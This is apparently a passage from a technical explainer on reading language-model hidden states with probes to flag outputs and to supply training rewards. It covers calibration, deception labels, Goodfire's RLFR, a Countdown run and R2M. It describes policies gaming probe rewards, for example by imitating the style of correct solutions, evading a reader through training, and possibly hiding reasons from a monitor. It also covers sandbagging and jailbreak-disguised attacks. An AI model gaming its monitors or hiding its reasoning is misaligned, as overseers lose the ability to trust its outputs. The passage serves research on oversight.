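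Calibration also depends on how common bad outputs are. Suppose researchers calibrate a probe on data in which half the outputs are bad, and then use it where only 10% are. In the calibration data, a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1 that the output was bad. The new setting multiplies those odds by 1/9, so only half of the outputs with that score are bad. The ranking of outputs doesn't change, but a reward that used the score as a probability would penalize them far too heavily.

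Developers must also choose a threshold for flagging outputs. Wong and colleagues normally set it so that the probe flagged 5% of the good outputs in a validation set. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of several error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic.

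When bad outputs are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce many wrong flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and a probe has 70% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 70 bad outputs and 45 of the 900 good ones, so about 61% of its flags are correct. If only ten of the 1,000 outputs were bad, about 12% of its flags would be correct, and if half were bad, about 93% would be. If the policy gradually learns to cheat during a training run, the probe's flags could therefore go from mostly wrong to mostly correct while its recall and false positive rate stay the same.

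The false positive rate can change too, as it did when Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of deception and related behaviors, then tested it on code. They chose three thresholds that gave false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the deception data. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

| Intended false positive rate | Actual rate on code | Recall on code | Correct flags if 10% of outputs are bad |
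| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 64% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 37% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 20% |

The loosest threshold flagged four times as many good outputs as intended. A developer therefore needs at least a sample of good outputs from the setting where the probe will run. Good outputs are usually much easier to collect than examples of an unknown exploit.

### New domains, random labels and a judge of the text

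A readout that does well on held-out examples of the same kind should then be tested on examples of a different kind. For code, medical advice and biographies, Wong and colleagues trained one probe on the task's own outputs and another on examples of a related property from outside the task. On code, the task-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the deception probe. On medical advice, where the model learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, the task-trained probe scored 0.91 and a general sycophancy probe 0.65. On biographies, the task-trained probe scored 0.92 and a general hallucination probe 0.68. The test sets were not identical, but these gaps are large. The general probes had learned something specific to their training data. The task-trained probes show that the hidden states did contain a usable signal, so poor results in a new domain are a reason to change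 the training data before giving up on the method.

A readout that works in one new domain may fail in another. The windowed probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training), but 42% when Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten the attacks as stories.

Another test measures how much the probe can learn by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe can label "walk" as a verb either because the hidden state represents the word's role in the sentence or because the probe has memorised the word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured memorisation by giving each distinct word a random label that stayed the same throughout the data. They called this a control task and defined selectivity as accuracy on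 the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real labels and 92% on the random ones has a selectivity of five points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what the hidden states represent. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

But low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the hidden states came from a random model, so the control score depends on the states as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike real language. A control task gives "love" the same label whether it is used as a noun or a verb, which rewards pure memorising.

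High selectivity also doesn't prove that a probe has learned the target property. A probe that had learned only to detect the game of fiction in *Rift*'s prompts would do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it had learned nothing about lying. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the hidden states encode the target property.

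A more specific control can catch this kind of error when researchers know what to suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to tell successful cases from failed ones using the hidden states from a model's written reasoning. Success was more common at some positions in the reasoning than at others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other connection between state and label. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

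The same method would work for a probe that judges outputs. Researchers could shuffle the labels among answers to the same question, or among answers of similar length. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels predicts them as well as the original probe predicts the real ones, the original is mostly detecting question difficulty or answer length.

Finally, the readout needs a baseline that sees only the text. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. The weighted error was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.64% for the selected probe and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe did not beat the two larger models, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. They also tried using the probe first and sending only uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors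 than either alone, though the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. These probes judge users' prompts, so the results may not carry over to a model's own outputs.

If a text judge trained on the same labels does as well as the probe, using the hidden states may still save money, but it has not provided any information that we couldn't get from the text.

### Detecting a property and changing it

An intervention like the swap of soccer for rugby can also test a probe's direction. If adding a direction for cheating makes the model cheat more, the direction affects the behavior. If nothing happens, the probe may still be a good detector, but it is picking up something the model does not use at that point. If removing a direction has no effect, that is weaker evidence, because the model may also represent the same property along other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its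 subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

A probe can fail an intervention test even when the model uses the property, because the best direction for detecting the property may differ from the direction in which the property shifts the hidden state. In the two-number example, suppose cheating adds (2, 1) to the hidden state, and the length of the answer adds some multiple of (1, 2), positive for long answers and negative for short ones. If the contribution from length averages to zero among both good and bad outputs, the bad outputs still average (2, 1) and the good ones (0, 0), so the difference of means is still (2, 1).

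The direction (2, −1) separates the two groups perfectly. Cheating adds 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 to the score, and length adds 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The state (1, 2), a long but honest answer that the difference of means flagged, now scores 0. A logistic probe with enough data would find something close to this direction. Its second weight is negative even though cheating raises the second number, because the probe uses that number to cancel the effect of length. Adding (2, −1) to the hidden state to make the model cheat would therefore push the second number the wrong way.

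Fel and colleagues draw the same distinction. When a property moves hidden states in a fixed direction and other factors are controlled, the difference of means estimates that direction, while training a probe may produce a different one that detects the property more accurately. They tested this on bird pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could get the training pictures right from the background alone. They trained the classifier not to rely on the background, using a direction calculated from pictures of 64 birds, each placed on both backgrounds. The difference of means worked better for this than the probes they tried.

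This was a vision task with unusually clean pairs. Two answers that differ only in honesty are much harder to write, and without such pairs the difference of means will also include whatever else differs between the groups. A logistic probe is therefore usually better for flagging outputs, as long as the unwanted factor keeps affecting the hidden states in the same way. The difference of means is probably better for changing the model's behavior, provided that the examples are well matched.

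### The trouble with labelling deception

Whether a model is deceiving someone depends partly on what it believes and what it is trying to achieve, so running tests or looking up facts is not enough to settle the question. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector for it.

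A strategy can be hard to distinguish from a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest checking whether the dog changes its behavior when the owner is clearly skeptical. They see the same ambiguity in a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. The reward favored applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may only have learned a habit of describing some people more harshly.

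Role-play also makes dishonesty hard to label. MASK, a test of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and the adrenaline in his veins before the agent lied. MASK would label this reply dishonest, although the model may only have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the author of such a prompt probably had, it often answered that the author was an AI safety researcher. They didn't ask directly whether the prompt was realistic because that question could itself have made the model suspicious.

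A prompt can also change what the model believes, and a false statement may then be sincere. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always got it to stop. A researcher who labelled both kinds of false statement as lies would train the probe on a mixture of pretence and honest error.

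Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Labelling every statement that the model knows to be false would avoid the question of whether it intends to deceive, but researchers would still have to determine what it believes and whether it is playing a role. A model's written reasoning sometimes includes an explicit intention to deceive, which provides a clear label. But deception without written reasoning would then be labelled honest, and the probe might learn to detect only deception that a reader could already find in the reasoning. Developers can also train a model to believe something false, but they need the same uncertain methods to confirm that it does. Smith and colleagues see more promise in models that take actions as well as make statements, because an action that contradicts a statement is better evidence of belief than a second statement.

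They claim only that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simpler examples work on strategic deception, not that such detectors will fail. In the meantime, a score should be named after what its labels measured. The deception probe that Wong and colleagues tested on code was trained on datasets of lies, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Its AUROC of 0.84 shows that what it learned from these examples transfers to some extent to rewritten tests, but not that it detects an intention to deceive, because a model can rewrite a test out of habit.

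## Using the readout to choose outputs and to reward them

### Choosing among samples

The most cautious way to use a readout is best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers without changing the policy's weights. Developers usually get the scores from a reward model with billions of weights, so they have to run a second large network.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, replaced that network with a small readout called SWIFT. For each token, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and computes two weighted sums of it. One sum is a reward r for the token. The other, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, is a gate g that sets how much the token counts. The answer's score is

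score = Σ g r / Σ g

where both sums run over the tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 weights, compared with roughly 7 to 13 billion for the reward models in the comparison. The researchers trained it on 6,000 problems per dataset, with eight answers to each, which they labelled right or wrong using reference solutions. They tested it on 500 problems.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B gets 47.2% right with a single answer per problem. The table shows its accuracy when different scorers choose among several of its answers.

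| Scorer | 4 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWIFT | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Skywork (text) | 52.2% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| Eurus, fine-tuned on the same data (text) | 51.8% | 53.0% | 50.2% |
| Starling (text) | 50.4% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

The fine-tuned Eurus model is the most useful comparison because it was trained on the same problems and answers but used only the text. It still trailed SWIFT by up to 12 points, so the labels alone don't explain SWIFT's lead. But on the easier problems of GSM8K, the two averaged almost the same, at 89.0% and 88.4%. SWIFT is good evidence that a tiny readout can compete with large reward models on maths. It doesn't show how much the readout improves on majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no training, because the main comparison leaves that method out.

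Selecting answers with a poor scorer can reduce accuracy, a form of overoptimization that occurs without any training. When Starling chose among answers from another model, Ministral-8B, accuracy on MATH was 51.0% with a single answer, 53.8% with four and 47.0% with 64.

Still, best-of-N can only return one of the N responses sampled from the policy, which limits the damage. The chance that it returns a particular response is therefore at most N times the chance of getting that response in a single sample. If the policy produces a certain nonsensical response that the readout overrates once in a million samples, best-of-32 returns it at most 32 times in a million.

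The KL divergence between the selected outputs and the policy's ordinary outputs has a limit too. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by score, and let u be the share of the policy's output that scores lower than a given response. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N samples falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its probability density is N u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected outputs gives

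KL = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N−1)/N

Ties between scores can only reduce the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound. For N = 32 it gives 3.47 − 0.97, or about 2.5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Doubling N adds less than 0.7 nats to the bound.

Training can move a policy much further from the original model than best-of-N sampling can. *Features as Rewards* measured this divergence after 360 steps of training on probe scores. It averaged about 0.015 nats per token in correct factual claims. If every token in a 1,000-token answer diverged by this much, the total would be about 15 nats, and best-of-N would need around nine million samples to move as far.

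### Two ways to lower a penalty

Best-of-N has to generate N answers for every prompt. Developers who train on the score hope to make the first answer good enough, but this adds a risk that can be seen in the gradient of the training objective.

Suppose a readout assigns a cost c(x, y, φ) to each response y, where φ stands for the weights of the reader, the model whose hidden states go into the readout. The average cost over the policy's responses to a prompt is

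C(θ) = Σ π_θ(y|x) c(x, y, φ)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. If the policy is its own reader, φ is the same as θ, and a change in the policy's weights affects both factors. The product rule then gives two terms. Since ∇π equals π ∇log π, both can be written as averages over the policy's own responses:

∇C = E[c(x, y, θ) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] + E[∇c(x, y, θ)]

Fel and colleagues derive this gradient for a cost that accumulates token by token. The first term changes which texts the policy writes by making high-cost responses less likely, and it needs only the value of the cost. The second term changes the score of a fixed text, and it exists only if the software backpropagates through the readout into the policy's weights.

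Suppose a policy cheats in 40% of its answers, and the readout gives cheating a penalty of 0.8 and honest work a penalty of 0.1. The average penalty is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. If the policy stops cheating, the average falls to 0.1. It also falls to 0.1 if the policy cheats as often as before but the weights change so that the readout gives cheating a penalty of 0.1. Both changes improve the training objective by the same amount.

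A developer can remove the second term by detaching the score, so that the software treats it as a constant when calculating the gradient. Most reinforcement learning already works this way. But Fel and colleagues point out that detaching the score does not freeze the reader. The next update computes hidden states with new weights, so a text's score can still change as a side effect of training, and the policy may learn to evade the readout.

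### Which model to read

Developers can keep the score of a fixed text constant by reading the hidden states of a model they aren't training.

| Reader | What training can change | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy, with gradients through the score | The texts and, directly, the score of a given text | No extra model, but more computation for the gradient |
| The policy, with the score detached | The texts and, as a side effect, the score of a given text | Little |
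| A frozen copy of the original policy | Only the texts | A second copy in memory |
| A separate frozen model | Only the texts | A second model, which can be smaller |

Many training runs already keep a frozen copy of the model for the KL penalty, so using that copy as the reader may add no overhead. In an experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues also got better results with a frozen copy than with the continuously updated probes they tried.

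A frozen copy of the policy becomes a less reliable guide to the policy's uncertainty as training proceeds. At the start, the two are identical, so the copy's states can show that the policy was guessing when it wrote a date. Later, they show only what the original model computes when it reads that date. If the policy has since learned the date, the copy's states may still indicate a guess. The score then depends only on the text, as an ordinary reward model's does, and the policy can still raise it by writing text that the readout overrates. A separate model has this limitation from the first step because its states never contained the policy's uncertainty.

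### Training a model to correct its own claims

In *Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire aimed to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to detect and correct false claims in its own long answers. Its method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), used a frozen copy of the model as the reader.

The researchers first collected about 77,000 answers, which contained almost five million checkable claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked up each claim on the web twice, and the researchers marked a claim as undecided if the two verdicts differed. About 23% of the claims were unsupported. For each of these, Gemma chose whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, then wrote a short continuation that did so. When Gemini graded the results, only 15% of the corrections had fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions had withdrawn the right part of the claim.

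The researchers used these labels to train four probes on the original model's hidden states. One locates claims, and another estimates whether a claim is false. The other two estimate whether a correction or retraction succeeds, and their estimates supply the reward.

For each batch of training data, the policy writes 512 long answers. The frozen copy reads them, and the first two probes flag claims with a score of at least 0.7. The policy then writes 32 attempts to deal with each of 1,024 flagged claims. The frozen copy reads these attempts, and either the correction probe or the retraction probe scores them. The algorithm then compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same claim and updates the policy.

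A probe that estimates whether a correction succeeds may give a high score to text that is unreadable or vague. The paper therefore describes the reward as the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and substance, which the frozen Gemma provides in words. In the detailed procedure, these ratings act as gates and caps:

- An illegible or badly formatted attempt gets −0.2.
- An attempt gets 0 if it is too vague, mentions the correction exercise itself or takes a different action from the one it announced.
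- Any other correction gets the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. If it fails a stricter test of whether it supplies the right kind of information, the upper limit is 0.65.
- Any other retraction gets the probe's score minus a number λ, limited to the same range and then multiplied by 0.65.

A legible, specific correction with a probe score of 0.8 therefore earns 0.8. With λ at 0.1, a retraction with the same score earns 0.65 × 0.7, or about 0.46. Retractions are given a lower reward because retracting a claim is easier than finding the right fact. λ rises when retractions exceed 40% of valid attempts and falls when they drop below that share. Without this adjustment, the policy might have retracted everything. After 60 steps, it was retracting about half of the detected errors and fixing fewer than 3%. By step 360, it was retracting 36% and fixing 17%.

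### Where the 58% comes from

Goodfire tested the result on 999 new prompts, with Gemini again checking the claims, and reports a 58% fall in hallucinations. The original model made about 17.5 unsupported claims per answer. The trained policy made 15.8 when it wrote without help, a fall of 10%. The number dropped to 9.6, a further 35 percentage points, when the software flagged suspicious claims and inserted the policy's corrections and retractions as the answer grew. Subtracting the errors that the insertions resolved, and adding back the true claims that they spoiled, gives about 7.4 and accounts for the last 13 points.

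The largest part thus comes from inserting corrections into the text. After correcting an early mistake, the policy doesn't build on it, and the insertions may also make the rest of the answer more careful. Answers with insertions contained slightly fewer claims (59, down from 64), but without them the number hardly changed, so the policy had not achieved its 10% by saying less.

Much of the effect does not require reinforcement learning. The table compares systems on the same measure, in which a correctly retracted claim counts as resolved. The paper's appendix contains the counts needed to calculate the figures for the original model and for the trained policy with one attempt.

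| System | Fall in hallucinations |
| --- | --- |
| Trained policy alone | 10% |
| Original model with monitoring and insertions | 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on the labelled attempts, with monitoring and insertions | 39% |
| Trained policy with monitoring and insertions, one attempt per claim | 57% |
| The same, with the best of 32 attempts | 58% |

According to *Features as Rewards*, inserting the untrained model's text already prevented about 25% of hallucinations. With one attempt per claim, reinforcement learning added about 25 points to what monitoring alone achieved. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of labels by 17 points, although the fine-tuned model was a single run. The probe reward clearly helped, but its effect was about half the headline result.

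The appendix also shows a drawback of the training. When the probe wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model maintained the claim in about a third of cases, but the trained policy almost never did. This is because maintaining a claim earned 0, while an acceptable correction or retraction earned a positive reward. About one in seven flagged claims was true, so the policy wrongly corrected or retracted roughly one true claim per answer. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken insertion disrupted the rest of the text. In one, the policy discussed a real Supreme Court case, then said it knew of no such case and kept retracting its own text.

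Another weakness of the test is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. If Gemini consistently rejects a certain kind of true claim, the policy can learn to avoid such claims, and the score will improve. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes gross errors unlikely but can't rule out a shared bias.

The probes were better at selecting outputs than the model's own ratings. With a single attempt, the original Gemma model resolved about 17% of the errors that the monitor caught. Choosing among 256 attempts raised this to 34% with the probes and to 22% when Gemma rated the attempts from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained a policy on Gemma's ratings, and it hallucinated more. They did not repeat that experiment with the final method.

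The researchers put the cost of computing rewards for the first 300 steps at $3,818, about a ninetieth of their estimate for Gemini with web search. (A shorter summary on Goodfire's website puts about 360 steps at roughly $2,500.) That covers 128 processors for 12.43 hours but not the labels for the probes. Labeling requires checking five million claims twice in batches of ten and grading some 660,000 attempts, which would cost nearly $60,000 at the price per search request used in the Gemini estimate. With the labels included, one run of RLFR would cost about a sixth as much as using Gemini, and the savings would grow each time someone reused the probes.

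Goodfire's experiment is good evidence that a frozen reader can supply a useful reward for a few hundred steps. It is weaker evidence that training on the probes makes a model more truthful on its own, since that effect was only 10%.

### Training a generator of tasks

A second experiment avoids the problem of a shared grader. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* trains a model, the generator, to write tasks that are useful for training another model, the solver. The researchers count a task as useful if the solver succeeds in one, two or three of eight attempts, because a model learns little from tasks it always or never solves. A single attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes, so the researchers ran the solver once on a collection of tasks and trained a probe to predict usefulness from the hidden states of a frozen copy of the generator. During reinforcement learning, the generator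 receives a fixed penalty for an invalid task and the probe's raw score for a valid one.

After training, the researchers measured usefulness by running the solver on newly generated tasks, so the result does not depend on the probe. For code puzzles, the share of useful tasks rose from 10.1% to 20.0% with a solver of three billion weights, and from 5.3% to 12.6% with one of seven billion. In a single run on software bugs, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6% on code repositories that the researchers had not used in training.

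Part of this improvement comes from the validity check, which is an ordinary program. In the first comparison, the share of valid puzzles rose from 67% to 91%. If invalid puzzles count as useless, the share of valid puzzles that were useful rose from about 15% to 22%. So a little over a third of the gain would have occurred if the generator had only learned to write valid puzzles.

The probes were weak, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on useful and on useless tasks) between 59% and 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Reinforcement learning can work with a weak signal because it averages over many outputs, provided that the probe gives them different scores. The researchers therefore measured how much each reward varied across the original generator's tasks. In maths and code, the gains followed this variance more closely than they followed the probe's accuracy, although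 four probes are too few to establish a rule.

The paper also reports a generator trained on the solver's actual results. This used 53,664 solver attempts, compared with 22,592 to label the probe's training data, but only 14.0% of the generator's puzzles were useful. It is surprising that the probe's predictions worked better as a reward than the results they predict. This may be because eight attempts give a noisy yes or no, while the probe gives a graded score. But the paper reports no range for the direct method, so it is too early to conclude that a probe is generally the better reward.

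The main failure was a loss of variety. Before training, the most common topic accounted for 32% of the code puzzles. Afterwards, about 74% were about sorting. The reward scores each puzzle separately, so repeating a topic doesn't lower it. Using the lower score of two probes reduced the share of sorting puzzles to 69%, but the share of useful puzzles fell to 17.3%. A weaker KL penalty reduced variety further, and a maths run with the penalty weight at 0.02 collapsed completely.

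The researchers also tested a separate reader by keeping the probe and the frozen Qwen3.5-4B model but training Mistral-7B as the generator. The share of useful maths tasks rose from 7.4% to 26.4%, so the reader does not have to be a copy of the policy. The share of useful code puzzles rose from 5.2% to 9.6%, but the share of valid ones rose from 39.6% to 67.4%, which could explain most of the gain in useful puzzles.

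This experiment is stronger evidence than Goodfire's that a probe reward can improve what the probe was meant to predict, because the researchers checked the outcome with real attempts. It isn't fully independent support, since the method builds on RLFR and the two papers share an author. The researchers measured how often the solver succeeds at the new tasks but didn't measure how much it learns from them.

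### One probe in several roles

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in a Stanford course project titled *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, report a much worse result. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program can check every answer. After ordinary training on the program's verdicts, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning could predict, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the answer would be right.

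Using the probe to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy on new problems from 54.9% to 67.0%. But the model became much less accurate when the probe's score was used as the reward in further training. The score and the true accuracy stayed close together for about 30 steps, but after 100 steps the score had reached 0.99 and accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from the model before its training on verdicts, the score passed 0.9 within 30 steps while accuracy fell almost from the start.

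The policy had learned to write in the style of a correct solution. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven features of that style, including "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and verification phrases. In ordinary training, these features were more common in correct answers, so the probe could learn the association. In the second run, every response contained at least three of them, and they no longer helped predict correctness. When asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, this policy wrote that it would give a step-by-step analysis and then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

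The position of the probe made this easier. The probe read the state at the token that closes the reasoning, before the policy wrote its answer. The answer therefore could not affect the reward, and the policy had no incentive to make it match the reasoning. A probe at the end of the answer might have failed too.

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is less safe the more "gradient access" the policy has to it. That phrase is misleading because, as they describe the runs, the probe's score was an ordinary reward, so only the first of the gradient's two terms was present. They reloaded their reader from the latest version of the policy in each round, whereas Goodfire kept its reader fixed. But the policy got undeservedly high scores from the probe by using certain phrases in the text, and a permanently frozen reader would probably have overrated those phrases too.

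Other differences could explain why this reward failed while the two others helped. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.02 in Goodfire's run and 0.05 to 0.1 for the task generators. The reward had no separate check on the text. The model was also far smaller, and the researchers did not repeat the reward experiment on a larger one. The project shows that a probe with near-perfect accuracy on existing outputs can still fail as a reward, but not which of these differences caused the failure.

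They also tested whether training had changed the role of the probe's direction inside the model. Before training, pushing the hidden state along this direction affected accuracy no more than pushing it in a random direction. After training, pushing it along the probe's direction gave accuracy 8 points higher than a random push. This could mean that the policy had begun to use the direction, but the evidence is weak, because a push twice as strong left accuracy 5 points lower.

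Two further runs kept the program's verdict in the reward. In the first, the researchers multiplied the verdict by the probe's score. A wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, even with a perfect probe score, so the policy could no longer earn a high reward just by imitating the style of a correct solution. In the second, the policy wrote eight responses to each problem and learned only from the four that the probe ranked highest. Neither run collapsed. Accuracy on the first answer was higher than with the verdict alone, by 2.8 points in the first run and 1.5 in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant when the researchers counted one response per problem. The second policy also wrote an average of only 0.91 answers per response, so at least 9% of its responses contained no answer. The researchers describe this policy as committing early, which leaves out the responses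 with no answer.

Another method called RLFR, from October 2025, also adds a reward based on hidden states to a reward for correct answers. It trains a flow model, a network that learns the pattern of a set of vectors, on hidden states from good solutions, then scores the policy's states by how far they deviate from that pattern. No one has to label a property such as honesty, but the method rewards resemblance to good solutions, which the Countdown policy learned to produce without solving the problem. Because the method still checks the final answer, it does little to show whether hidden states can replace such a check.

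The last proposal in the Stanford report is to use the probe as a baseline. When the algorithm compares an answer's reward with the average reward of the others, that average is the baseline. Yeung and Ramaswamy would replace it with the average probe score of the other answers and keep the program's verdict as the reward. The baseline b for an answer y does not depend on y, so its average contribution to the gradient is

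E[b ∇log π(y|x)] = b Σ ∇π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1. A mistaken probe therefore cannot push the policy in any direction on average, though it can make the updates noisier. If all the answers to a problem are right and the probe gives each a score of 0.2, every answer receives an advantage of 0.8, whereas the usual baseline would give 0. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this method but did not compare it with ordinary training, so the claim that it is safe rests on the mathematics alone.

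## Giving the policy's hidden states to a reward model

A developer who already has a reward model can give it the policy's hidden states as an extra input, so a probe doesn't have to supply the whole reward. Huang and colleagues built such a model, called R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model). An ordinary reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, which is one cause of overoptimization. In their summary for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Huang and colleagues describe R2M as a way to keep the reward model matched to the policy during training.

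### The measurements behind the idea

Huang and colleagues first checked whether hidden states differ between preferred and rejected answers. They took 100 of each from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with ranked answers, and fed them through LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. At layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, they averaged the hidden states over each answer's tokens and computed the cosine similarity of all 19,900 pairs of answers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Pairs of answers that were both preferred or both rejected were more similar on average than mixed pairs, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

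Such a gap is easy to get. After scaling every vector to length 1, the expected gap is

average same-label similarity − average mixed similarity = ½ |m₁ − m₂|²

where m₁ and m₂ are the average vectors of the preferred and rejected answers. The right-hand side is half the squared length of the difference of means, so it is positive whenever the groups differ systematically in any way, including length or formatting.

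For 300 of these pairs, the researchers also compared how similar the two hidden states were at layer 30 with the difference between the scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model they later used for training. Pairs with more similar states tended to have smaller differences in score. But similar texts tend to have both similar states and similar scores, so most good representations of text would probably show this correlation.

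The researchers also ran two smaller checks on a policy during training. For one prompt with four answers, they compared the states that the policy computed at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240, and found that the states for the same text had changed considerably. They also sorted the policy's answers by hand into hacked and normal ones, eight of each per prompt. The average similarity between states was 0.67 among hacked answers, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the groups. The states can therefore help to identify hacking, but a judge that reads only the text may be able to do so too. In the researchers' example, the policy had learned that the reward model gave high scores to apologies, which are easy to see in the text.

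### How R2M combines the two models

The scoring head is the part of a reward model that turns the final token's last-layer hidden state into a score, and H will stand for the hidden state it receives. R2M adds a second vector, which it builds from the policy's last-layer states for every token of the prompt and response. It does this with cross-attention, an operation in which a vector from one network determines how much weight each vector from another network receives:

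q = W_q H, kᵢ = W_k hᵢ, vᵢ = W_v hᵢ

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Ĥ = W_o Σ aᵢ vᵢ

Here hᵢ is the policy's state at token i, d is the length of q (2,048 in the experiments), and training adjusts the four matrices W. This works much like an attention probe, except that q depends on how the reward model itself processes the response. The matrices also convert between vectors of different lengths, so the policy and the reward model can be different models. If both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, the matrices contain about 34 million weights, less than half a percent of the weights in an eight-billion-weight reward model.

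R2M then mixes the old vector with the new one and passes the result to the scoring head:

H_final = ω H + (1 − ω) Ĥ, with ω = max(½ + ½ cos(πt/T), Ω)

where t is the current training step, T the total number of steps and Ω a minimum. At the start ω is 1, so the scores are those of the original reward model. Halfway through it would be 0.5 if Ω were lower than that. In the reported runs Ω was 0.7 for the Qwen policy and 0.6 for the others, so ω stopped falling after 37% or 44% of training, and the original vector always had the larger weight.

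The policy computes these states anyway, so R2M adds little computation. Moving them between machines could take longer, because a 512-token text with 4,096 numbers per token produces about 2.1 million numbers. Huang and colleagues suggest putting a copy of the cross-attention module on the policy's machine, so that the machines would exchange only one vector each way per response.

### How the two models train each other

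The policy learns through REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the method that compares each answer's score with the average of the others. For K answers to the same prompt, the advantage of answer j is

Aⱼ = rⱼ − (sum of the other scores) / (K − 1)

If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last answer's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three, or 6 − 2 = 4. The first three answers have advantages of −2.67, −1.33 and 0. The researchers also tested GRPO, a similar method that divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

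After each round of policy training, R2M updates the reward model. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring answer as rejected. It recomputes their scores with fresh hidden states from the policy and applies the Bradley-Terry loss. In the example, R2M would pair the answers that scored 6 and 1. If recomputing left those scores unchanged, the loss would be ln(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007.

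Late in training, a policy's answers to the same prompt become more alike and receive nearly equal scores, so R2M adds another term to the loss, the group reward entropy. To calculate it, R2M subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the standard deviation and uses a softmax to turn the results into shares p that sum to one. The entropy, −Σ p log p, is highest when all the shares are equal, and R2M minimises it. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give shares of about 0.05, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.72 and an entropy of 0.87, compared with 1.39 for four equal shares. The full loss weights the Bradley-Terry part by 0.7 and the entropy by 0.3. R2M updates only the cross-attention matrices and the scoring head, while the language model inside the reward model stays frozen.

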